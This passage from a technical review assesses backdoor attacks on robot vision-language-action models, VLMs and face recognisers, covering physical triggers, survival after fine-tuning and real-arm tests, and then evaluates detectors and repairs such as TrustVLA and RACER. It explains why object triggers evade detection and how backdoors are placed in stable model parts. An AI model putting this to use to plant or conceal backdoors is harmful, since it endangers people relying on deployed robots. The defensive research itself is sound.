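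BadVLA's scores after compression or noise all match what the formula gives if the robot failed every run with the trigger, so its small losses come entirely from the second factor, ordinary performance, and not from a weaker trigger. Most of the completion rates are multiples of 1/60, which suggests 60 runs per group. With no completed tasks in 60 runs, the true completion rate with the trigger could still be as high as 6%.

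INFUSE's trigger lost a little of its effect under compression. With the trigger present, the robot completed about 3% of tasks before compression and an estimated 7% at quality 20. That estimate is derived from the average score and assumes the clean model's results stayed the same. The rest of the fall from 95.3% to 87.5% reflects poorer ordinary performance.

### Whether the model learned a mug or a blue patch

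Both papers infer from these results that the backdoors depend on something more abstract than pixel detail. Zhou and colleagues attribute the results to "robust semantic features", meaning that the model responds to the mug as a kind of object.

The BadVLA results can't support this, because the trigger in the compression and noise tests was probably a plain block of pixels. BadVLA tested a block, a red mug and a red stick, and the ordinary completion rates on unprocessed images in those tests match the block's in all four groups of tasks. A block has no meaning for the model to recognise, yet it survived at least as well as INFUSE's objects.

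Size and plainness are enough to explain both results. The smallest trigger in the BadVLA size test covered 1% of the image, or about 22 pixels across in OpenVLA's 224-pixel input. A real mug can look just as large. If it is 8 centimetres wide and stands a metre from a camera with a focal length of 600 pixels, it is 48 pixels wide in a photograph 480 pixels high, and 22 pixels wide after the photograph is shrunk to a height of 224. JPEG compression preserves plain areas of that size. If the noise setting of 0.08 refers to pixel values between 0 and 1, the noise is about 20 brightness levels, but averaging over one of the encoder's 14-by-14-pixel patches reduces it to about 1.5.

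*FlowHijack* (An, Luo et al., 2026) came closer to testing whether a model responds to a trigger's meaning. Its trigger was the state of an object, such as a cup turned upside down. The attack targeted π0, a model that generates smooth movements by gradually refining random noise. In simulation, the robot failed nearly every time when the cup was inverted, but only about 10% of the time when it was upright or lying on its side. The model had therefore learned more than the cup's colour or presence. It may still have learned an outline instead of the idea of an inverted cup. Testing an inverted cup of a different shape and colour would help to distinguish the two.

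An and colleagues also changed the size of the inverted cup. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time when the cup was between half and twice its original size, but only 21% of the time at 1% of that size. They take this as evidence of a "semantic representation", but a model that had learned only a shape or a colour would also miss a cup that small. A cup 20 pixels wide would shrink to a fifth of a pixel wide if 1% refers to its width, or to 2 pixels wide if it refers to its area.

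These tests used the group of tasks on which the attack worked best. On the longer tasks in LIBERO-10, the same backdoor caused failure in 64% of runs with the inverted cup, compared with 17% of runs without the trigger.

A direct test of whether the model has learned the object or its colour as the trigger would be to replace the blue mug with a blue box of the same size, and then with a white mug. If the box activates the backdoor and the white mug doesn't, the model has learned the colour.

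### Survival after further training

The two papers report different results on whether BadVLA's backdoor survives when a user trains the model further. *BadVLA* reports average scores of 91% to 98% after retraining on clean data for other tasks. When Zhou and colleagues planted the same kind of backdoor in a base model and then fine-tuned it on clean data, the average score was 31.7%. The results may differ because BadVLA's method depends on keeping the image-processing part of the model frozen during clean training. Zhou and colleagues object that an attacker can't control how a user trains the model.

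Zhou and colleagues designed INFUSE for that situation. They first measured which parts of the model change least during fine-tuning. The vision encoder, the connector and the language model changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the part that produces movements. They then trained the backdoor into only these stable parts, before any user received the model. After the user's fine-tuning, the average score was 95.3%, compared with 42.2% when they poisoned the whole model and 10.8% when they poisoned only the parts that change most. The compression and noise scores in the table also come from models fine-tuned this way.

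FlowHijack's backdoor was less durable. After 10,000 steps of clean training, its success rate fell from 100% to 68% on one group of tasks and from 73% to 56% on another. Even so, these results are a reason not to rely on the experiment in which clean driving images nearly removed the football backdoor.

### Tests on real robot arms

The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes common objects as robust triggers for VLAs, but there is much less evidence from real robots than from simulation.

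| Study | Robot and model | Runs | Without the trigger | With the trigger | What varied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhou and colleagues | Franka Research 3, OpenVLA | Probably 100 per task and condition | 28.3% of tasks completed | 5.3% completed | Task and objects |
| Li and colleagues | Franka Emika, π0-fast | 200, division unclear | 60% completed | 50% carried out the attacker's task | Attacker's task |
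| An and colleagues | Franka Emika Panda, π0 | No count | "High" success, no figure | "Consistently" failed, no figure | Ten tasks, two scenes, several triggers |
| Wang and colleagues | UR3e, separate modules | 54 per vision model | 53% completed | 17% carried out the attacker's action | Instruction and vision model |

Zhou and colleagues ran their poisoned model on a robot arm with one fixed camera and gave it three tasks: knocking an object over, covering it with a towel and putting it in a box. The backdoor apparently carried over from a simulated mug to a real one, with an average score of 79.8%. But the robot often failed even without a backdoor. With the trigger present, a clean model failed 71% of the time and the backdoored one 94.7%. On the box task, the score of 88.9% comes from a fall in completed tasks from 18% to 2%. With 100 runs each, the 95% intervals are 12% to 27% and 1%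 to 7%, so the effect is real, but a person watching a few runs might not notice it.

Li and colleagues tested a harder attack. The robot arm's ordinary task was to put a blue cup on a plate. When a blue cube was on the table and the instruction contained a trigger phrase, the arm was supposed to pick up a piece of fried chicken and put it in the bin or, with a second model, on the plate. It did so in half of the runs, close to its 60% success rate on the ordinary task. If the 200 runs were divided among all the attacks they tried, the 50% figure might be based on as few as 40 runs, which would give a confidence interval of 35% to 65%.

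The cube may have contributed little to that result. In simulation, models trained with only a text trigger reached an average targeted success rate of 67%, compared with 46% for an object alone and 58% for both. Distance and light don't affect a text trigger because it doesn't pass through a camera. On the real arm, Li and colleagues also tested TabVLA, an attack that opens the gripper, with the blue cube as its only trigger. It succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 94% in simulation on the same type of model, where the trigger was a red dot added to the image. Because the triggers differ, the camera may not account for the whole drop. The fried-chicken models and the one trained on graffiti and a change of language still need to be tested with each trigger alone.

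An and colleagues used the most natural triggers, including an open drawer, a covered cup and a white bag in the background. In one example, the covered cup makes the gripper close just short of a bowl. In another, the white bag makes the hand stop some distance from an ink bottle. Both failures look like ordinary clumsiness, so the attack is hard to notice. For the same reason, it is a serious problem that An and colleagues don't report how often these failures happen with and without the trigger, since the robot might have failed anyway.

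In *TrojanRobot*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) attacked a different kind of system, in which a language model plans the task, a vision model locates the objects and separate software moves the arm. They inserted an extra VLM that changes the objects' names when the trigger is in view, so the robot may, for example, try to put the bin in the rubbish instead of the rubbish in the bin. They gave the robot 18 instructions three times each, with four different vision models.

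The 17% in the table is for a small VLM trained to respond to a yellow CD. Three stronger versions of the attack had average success rates between 35% and 56%, but they used GPT-4o with hidden instructions to look for an object. These versions aren't backdoors in the sense used here, because the behaviour wasn't trained into the model. They still show how much the result depends on the rest of the system. One version succeeded 83% of the time with one vision model and never with another, which also completed only 31% of ordinary tasks.

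Wang and colleagues also tested different cameras. Their small VLM gave the attacker's answer 38% of the time on images from the type of phone used to take the training pictures, 32% with the UR3e's camera and 22% with another robot's. These percentages are consistent with 20 images tested three times, so the differences could be due to chance. JPEG compression, noise and blur made no clear difference, but the trigger worked on only about a third of those images even without them. GPT-4o mistook a blue bin and a blue umbrella for the blue block, one of the triggers, which suggests that it relied partly on colour.

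### A moving arm and a stationary trigger

The TrojanRobot tests show activation in a fixed laboratory view. The inserted VLM changes the names of the objects the robot has to find, so it doesn't have to keep recognising the trigger throughout a long movement. FlowHijack's real-robot examples also show activation, but are reported without counts. Its simulated tests show tolerance of different sizes and positions, although the cup stayed still during each run.

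Zhou and colleagues' result is stronger because the backdoor affected whole tasks while the arm and the objects moved. But the camera stayed still, and a single early error could have caused the failure, so we don't know whether the model kept recognising the mug. The fried-chicken test is the best evidence that a backdoor can keep controlling the arm as the scene changes, since the arm had to complete a whole different job. It is not good evidence that a visual trigger survives, because the phrase was present throughout.

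More recent papers disagree on how promising visible triggers are. *State Backdoor* (2026) argues that they are unreliable in real settings because surroundings vary, and uses the arm's starting position as the trigger instead. It reports success rates above 90% with five VLAs and five real-world tasks. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (November 2026) returns to visible objects, optimising the texture, position and size of a three-dimensional trigger. It poisons only 1% of the training data and reports control over whole movements on a real robot.

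A wrist camera would be a harder test than any of the fixed views. As the hand moves from 60 to 15 centimetres away from a mug, the mug becomes four times as wide in the image and may leave the frame. The tester could also cover the trigger halfway through a run. If the robot returns to its proper task, the backdoor works only while the trigger is in view. If the robot continues with the attacker's task, a brief view of the trigger is enough, and later changes in distance or light may not matter.

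## Choosing a defence and testing it against physical triggers

A defender usually doesn't know what the trigger is, or whether the model has a backdoor at all. This rules out tests that require knowing the trigger, such as covering a mug that acts as the trigger halfway through a run. The choice of defence therefore depends mainly on which parts of the system the defender can access.

A defender who controls only the incoming images can alter them, for example by flipping or by shrinking and padding them, or screen them for signs of a trigger. A defender who has the model's weights can also search the model for a trigger, monitor its internal features or train it further, as Ni and colleagues did with clean driving images. A developer who has the training data can try to remove the poisoned examples, or train in a way that makes the backdoor harder to learn.

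### Four detectors and their assumptions

*STRIP* (2019) describes a detector that blends each incoming image with a series of others and checks how much the model's predictions change. Blending normally makes the predictions vary, so if they stay the same, a trigger is probably overriding the rest of the picture. This works only if the trigger is still recognisable in the blend.

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues) searches the finished model instead. For each label, it looks for a small change to the pixels that makes the model give that label to any image. If one label needs a much smaller change than the others, it gets a high anomaly score, and a score above 2 indicates a backdoor. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues) points out that such searches assume the trigger is a fixed pattern of limited size.

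The other two detectors examine the training data, using a model trained on it. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) relies on the idea that training amplifies the trigger's signal, so poisoned examples should stand apart from clean ones in the model's features. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) explains the calculation. For all the examples with one label, the detector finds the direction in which their features vary most, then scores each example by how far it lies along that direction:

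$$s_j=\big|(h_j-\bar h)\cdot v_1\big|$$

Here *h_j* is the feature vector of example *j*, *h̄* is the average for the label and *v*₁ is the direction of greatest variation. The detector flags examples with unusually high scores.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) also uses the model's features. The model labels a clean picture as the target person because of that person's face, but it gives a poisoned picture the same label because of someone else's face plus the trigger, so the two kinds should form separate groups in the model's last hidden layer. The method divides each label's examples in two using k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a chosen number of groups.

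*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that k-means produces two groups whether or not the data is poisoned, so the defender needs another rule to decide whether the split indicates poisoning. It also notes that the features of clean and poisoned examples separate poorly when the trigger is a single pixel, so subtle digital triggers can defeat this kind of detector too.

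### The four detectors on sunglasses, tattoos and tape

Wenger and colleagues ran all four detectors on their face-recognition models at a 25% poisoning rate, leaving out the unreliable earrings trigger. The table gives the share of backdoored models flagged for Neural Cleanse, and the share of triggered or poisoned images flagged for the other three.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | STRIP |
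| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dot stickers | 60% | 44% | 43% | 34% |
| Sunglasses | 10% | 41% | 47% | 41% |
| Tattoo, outline | 0% | 43% | 54% | 11% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 0% | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| White tape | 30% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Bandana | 0% | 45% | 42% | 39% |

There were apparently ten models for each trigger, one per target person, so a result of 0% is still consistent with a true detection rate of up to 28%. The failures are consistent with detection relying on a fixed pattern. A bandana folds differently in every photograph, and the training images were also flipped, rotated and shifted, so no single set of pixels reproduces the trigger.

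Spectral Signatures found 41% to 45% of the poisoned images, but when Wenger and colleagues removed the images it flagged and retrained the model, the attack success rate fell by less than two percentage points. With about 143 poisoned and 428 clean photographs, removing 44% of the poisoned ones leaves 80, still a poisoning rate of about 16%.

Activation Clustering had a false positive rate of 58% to 74%. If this is the share of clean images flagged, the detector flagged clean images more often than poisoned ones.

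Wenger and colleagues' explanation is that real objects resemble things the model has already learned to recognise, so triggered and clean images activate many of the same neurons. They measured correlations of 0.33 to 0.74 between the two sets of activations in the model's last fully connected layer. Sunglasses had the lowest correlation and so should have been the easiest trigger to detect, but Spectral Signatures found no more poisoned images with sunglasses than with any other object.

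The high poisoning rate may be another reason. Each person had about 43 clean training photographs, so the 143 poisoned ones outnumbered the target's clean ones by more than three to one. A detector that looks for a minority of unusual examples could mistake the clean photographs for the poisoned ones. Wenger and colleagues don't report the same tests with a digital patch on these face models, so we can't tell how much of the failure is due to the triggers being physical.

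### Why blending hides a real object

Wenger and colleagues set STRIP to flag 5% of clean images. If it flagged images at random, it would also catch about 5% of triggered images, so its 11% detection rate for the outline tattoo is only about six percentage points better than chance.

If the detector gives both photographs equal weight, each pixel in the blend is the average of the two originals, which halves every contrast within either photograph. The contrast of a digital patch of black and white squares falls from 255 brightness levels to about 128. If the other portrait has dark eyes of brightness 50 and skin of 170, the contrast between them falls from 120 to 60, so the patch is still the strongest pattern in the blend.

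An outline tattoo might have a brightness of 110 on skin of 170. Its contrast falls from 60 to 30, half that of the other person's eyes. The tattoo is now one faint line among several, and it was never that faint in the training images.

Sunglasses have more contrast, but blending makes them ambiguous. A lens of brightness 30 blended with the other person's skin, of brightness 170, gives (30 + 170)/2 = 100. Bare skin blended with the other person's dark hair, also of brightness 30, gives 100 as well. The lenses look like translucent shadows over the second face. The model's answer then changes from blend to blend, as it would for a clean image, so STRIP does not flag the photograph.

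These brightness values are only illustrative, but they fit the low scores for the two tattoos. They also suggest that weakening the blend wouldn't be a simple remedy. It would leave the trigger clearer, but it would also leave the original face clearer, so clean images would keep their labels more often too.

### Naming the trigger object

A defender who holds the weights of a face-recognition model can look for real objects instead of pixel patterns. Raj, Pal and Arora (2021), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, do this in two stages. They first search for a rough pattern *v* that makes the model give the suspected target label *t* to clean faces:

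$$\min_v\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell(f(x+v),t)+\lambda_1\,\mathrm{TV}(v)+\lambda_2\lVert v\rVert_1\big]$$

TV, or total variation, measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, so the second term favours smooth shapes. The third term keeps the pattern from spreading over the whole face. The result might be a greenish smear across the eyes. Nobody could wear that, so the second stage compares the smear with a collection of accessories and finds the best size and position for each. It then pastes each accessory onto clean faces and ranks the accessories by how often they produce the target label.

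Raj and colleagues tested 50 networks, each with a different trigger, such as a red hat or green sunglasses. The collection held similar accessories but not the exact ones the attacker had used. An object of the right type and colour was among the top five for 37 networks (74%, 95% interval 60% to 84%). A brute-force search that pasted every accessory at many positions and sizes achieved this for 28 networks (56%, 95% interval 42% to 69%).

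With 101 unrelated objects added to the collection, the gap widened to 68% versus 38%, so the first stage helps most when there are many candidates. A version whose first stage is equivalent to Neural Cleanse reached 66% on the original collection. A pixel search can therefore provide useful clues about a physical trigger even when it isn't a reliable detector.

Two-object triggers, such as a hat worn with a bow tie, were much harder to identify. The method found the right pair for two of ten networks, and brute force found it for none. The pairs the method suggested still produced the target label 89% of the time on average, so a defender could confirm that the model was unsafe without learning the attacker's exact choice.

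The method is less useful for deciding whether a network has a backdoor at all. In a test on ten clean and ten backdoored networks, a threshold that caught 94% of the backdoored ones also flagged half of the clean ones. Raj and colleagues describe these false alarms as inadvertent backdoors. They may be right, but a buyer using that threshold would still reject half of the clean networks. They also pasted in every trigger digitally. The defender should photograph people wearing the named object before relying on it, because Wenger and colleagues' sunglasses backdoor responded to only one of 15 other pairs.

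### Painting over the trigger in a robot's view

*TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a three-step defence meant to keep a backdoored robot working while the trigger is in view. The defender needs access to the model's internal features and a few trigger-free runs, but doesn't retrain the model.

1. Detect. At every layer, the method estimates the model's uncertainty about each visual token. On ordinary images, this varies across the scene, but a trigger makes it nearly uniform. A score combines this sign with two related ones, and a value above the range seen in trigger-free runs raises an alarm.
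2. Locate. The method picks out small regions that receive more attention in the later layers than in the model as a whole. It covers each one temporarily and recalculates the score. It accepts a region only if covering it brings the score back to normal.
3. Repair. Software fills the region in to match its surroundings, and the robot acts on the repaired image. If no region qualifies, the system reports a fault instead.

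CleanSight also uses attention to find the trigger, but removes visual tokens instead of repairing the image.

In simulation, Fu and colleagues tested OpenVLA with the BadVLA and INFUSE backdoors on the four groups of LIBERO tasks, with 500 runs per group and condition. Without a defence, the robot never completed a task when the trigger was present. With TrustVLA, the robot completed 84% to 98% of tasks under BadVLA and 87% to 97% under INFUSE. JPEG compression at quality 20 and added noise did not raise the completion rate above zero. TrustVLA raised no false alarms in 2,000 trigger-free runs for each backdoor, and it lowered ordinary performance by at most 1.2 percentage points.

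Most of the remaining failures under BadVLA came from the second step. When Fu and colleagues gave the method the trigger's location, the average completion rate rose from 90% to 96%. On a different model, π0.5, TrustVLA restored the completion rate with the trigger present to between 61% and 91%, and the rate was lowest on the longer tasks.

The physical trial used π0.5 on a real arm with two cameras. The trigger was a purple wooden block in the workspace. One task was to put toy strawberries in a bowl, and the other was to put an orange block on a plate and a red block on top of it. The table gives completed runs out of 30.

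| Task | Clean model | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, trigger | Backdoored, trigger, TrustVLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strawberries | 26 | 17 | 1 | 15 |
| Blocks | 30 | 28 | 1 | 24 |

The improvement is too large to be chance, although the 95% intervals for the last column are wide (33% to 67% for the strawberries and 63% to 90% for the blocks). This is direct evidence that a defence can work against a photographed object. However, Fu and colleagues report no trigger-free runs on the real arm with TrustVLA on, so we don't know how often it would raise a false alarm there or paint over something the robot needed.

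Harmless patches were tested only in simulation. A white patch and a grey one raised no alarms in 20 runs each, but with only 40 runs in total, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 9%. Neither patch closely resembled the trigger, so a purple toy or a bunch of grapes would be a harder test on the real arm.

The method also limits how much of the image it can paint over, which for OpenVLA is 16 of 256 visual tokens, or about 56 by 56 pixels of the input. An object close to a wrist camera could easily exceed that. If the trigger is part of the task, such as the cup the robot has to pick up, removing it from the image can't make the robot complete the task, and the best outcome is a safe stop.

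In a small simulated test, Fu and colleagues trained two BadVLA backdoors to keep the internal signs of the trigger close to normal. TrustVLA still detected the trigger in all 100 runs. The attacker tried to evade only TrustVLA's first step, so a backdoor trained to mislead the search for the trigger region might do better.

### Repairing or retraining a VLM

A company that downloads a VLM may prefer to remove any backdoor once, before deployment. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Are Equal*, developed a repair method called RACER that needs only 100 clean examples. It uses the angle between a token's feature vectors in neighbouring layers:

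$$I_t^{(l)}=1-\cos\big(H_t^{(l)},H_t^{(l+1)}\big)$$

*H* is the feature vector of token *t* at layer *l*. An active backdoor causes larger changes of direction in the deeper layers. These changes occur mainly in the visual tokens when the trigger is an image and mainly in the text tokens when it is text. RACER searches for small disturbances to the model's input features that produce the largest changes of direction, then trains the model to resist them while still answering the clean examples correctly.

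Wei and colleagues tested three VLMs with six kinds of trigger and two attack goals, 36 cases in all. RACER reduced the average attack success rate from 98.6% to 1.1%, and in 32 cases the rate fell to zero. The highest remaining rate was 20.4%, for a picture blended over the whole image on LLaVA-1.5. Ordinary training on the same 100 examples left many of the backdoors almost intact, including nearly all of those on Qwen2.5-VL.

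The defender can apply RACER without knowing whether the model has a backdoor, so its effect on clean models matters as much as a detector's false alarm rate would. RACER lowered clean models' accuracy on questions about photographs by about 2.5 percentage points, while caption scores rose for two models and fell for one.

RACER needs different settings for different models. When it gave visual and text tokens equal weight, refusal backdoors still succeeded 49% to 84% of the time. Wei and colleagues chose the weights by hand and left automatic selection to future work. A defender without triggered images would have no direct way to check the weights chosen for a new model.

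A developer who controls fine-tuning can act earlier, during training. In *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) copy every training image and disturb a random patch covering 1% to 5% of the copy's area. A backdoored model tends to give the same fixed answer to both versions, whereas ordinary answers vary a little. Their training therefore penalises answers that are too similar. It also keeps the model's internal features for the two versions close together and discourages overconfidence.

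The method weakened the backdoors but did not remove them. Across six attacks, three VLMs and two sets of photographs, it cut success rates to between 27% and 61%. The undefended rates, where available, were at least 95%. The method also lowered a clean model's COCO caption score from 98.9 to 89.4, and the extra copies roughly doubled training computation. In the same study, STRIP cut a digital patch's success rate only from 98.2% to 88.5%, so it can be weak against digital triggers as well as physical objects.

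Neither Wei and colleagues nor Fang and colleagues tested their method on photographed trigger objects. All their image triggers were digital, such as patches, overlays and warps. RACER is worth trying on real objects because it makes no explicit assumption about the trigger's shape, but that doesn't show it would work on them.

### A test for any of these defences

The following procedure applies to a detector, a repaired model or a defence that alters images. The tester needs a backdoored model with a known physical trigger and a clean model of the same type.

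1. Confirm that the trigger works without the defence, using photographs or runs in new scenes. A weak trigger makes any defence look good.
2. Fix the false alarm rate on trigger-free images from the deployed camera, and don't change the threshold afterwards. For a robot or car, set the rate per run or per drive. At 5% per image, a task that takes 200 images would cause about ten false alarms. It takes about 75 independent runs without a false alarm to bring the upper limit of the 95% interval down to 5%, and about 380 to bring it down to 1%.
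3. Add harmless objects that resemble the trigger, such as hats and scarves for a bandana. Record the alarm and the model's output separately, because an alarm is useful if the lookalike has activated the backdoor and a nuisance if it hasn't.
4. Measure ordinary performance with the defence on and off, for both the clean and the backdoored model. Use the system's real task. A repaired driving model should answer questions about roads, since a score on holiday photographs could hide a loss that matters.
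5. Test the real trigger at the distances, angles and light levels that the system will encounter. Report separately how often the defence raises an alarm, how often the attacker's output still appears and how often the system completes its proper task.
6. Retest with a backdoor trained against the finished defence, including every step of it. Keep the false alarm threshold from step 2, and check that the new trigger still works when the defence is off. Report this result beside the first one.
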